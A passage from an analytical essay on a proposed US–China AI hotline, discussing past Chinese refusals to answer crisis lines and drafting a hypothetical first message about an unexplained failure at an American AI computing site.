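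China may have had different reasons in each case. In 2001, officials may have been afraid to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. In 2023, the refusal was openly a protest. Some Chinese officials also object to crisis lines in principle, because they think the lines make American patrols near China safer and so will encourage more of them. But China does sometimes answer, as it did in October 2020, when General Li Zuocheng took General Milley's call.

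Beijing has cut off contacts over Taiwan in particular. After Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, it canceled several sets of military talks, and the two sides did not agree to restore high-level military communication until November 2023. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI channel may also be vulnerable because it grew out of trade talks. The current trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test it.

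China left American calls unanswered in 2001 and 2023 without planning any attack. An unanswered message during a Taiwan crisis would seem sinister, but it would be nearly as likely after an accident as after sabotage, so it should hardly change the 19 percent estimate. The governments could make silence easier to interpret by testing the line every day and requiring the person on duty to confirm receipt of every message without waiting for permission. The operators of the US–Soviet hotline sent test messages every hour, so they would have discovered an equipment failure within an hour.

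### A first message to Beijing

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, welcomes the channel but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A first message probably could not do that. It could still prevent some misunderstandings, much as Johnson's did in 1967. On the second evening of the imagined drills, Washington might send something like this:

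> A computing cluster at a commercial AI site in Texas stopped working at 2:10 p.m. and again at 5:40 p.m. Washington time today. Nobody was hurt. We do not know the cause. We think a fault is more likely than sabotage, and we have no evidence that China was involved. American AI companies are checking their networks and tightening security. We have not changed the readiness of our armed forces because of this failure. If we change it because of your exercise, we will tell you on the military line. Please check whether any organization in China, or any AI system operated from China, has entered this site's network in the past month. Please confirm that you have received this message, even if you cannot answer it yet. We will write again at 8 a.m. tomorrow, whether or not we know more.

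The exact times would help Chinese officials search their own records, including for an attack that one of their services carried out without telling them. The statement about military readiness has to be true when Washington sends it, and Washington has to correct it if it stops being true. The promise of another message at a fixed hour gives Beijing a reason to wait before reacting to rumors. The draft leaves out how the cluster failed because those details could show any attacker which method worked and reveal the laboratory's designs.

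Chinese officials might not believe any of it. Some could think the United States had made up the failure as a pretext for an alert, or as cover for moving a secret project to another site. The question about network access would look especially suspicious. If Chinese spies were in the network for ordinary espionage, a truthful answer would expose them, and Beijing might conclude that the United States had asked for that reason. Officials who remember the American explanation for the 1999 embassy bombing may also distrust any American story about an accident. Even officials who trusted the White House could doubt that it knew what had happened inside a private company.

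Washington would also have trouble interpreting Beijing's reply. Beijing would probably deny involvement, but a guilty government would deny it as readily as an innocent one, so the denial would leave the estimate close to 19 percent. An admission would be much more informative. If Beijing reported that a Chinese company's AI agent had entered the network by mistake, American investigators could look for traces of that agent, and China would have little reason to invent an embarrassing story unless it was covering for something worse. Ending the exercise at the published time would also reassure Washington, but mainly about the ships rather than the network intrusion.

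The two governments could make a crisis message more believable by using the channel for minor incidents first. Experts told VOA that exchanging information about recent incidents would be a good early sign that both sides were serious. If Chinese officials had already checked a dozen American reports and found them accurate, they would have some reason to believe one that arrived during a drill. But they would also know that a government planning to deceive them would want to build a good record beforehand.
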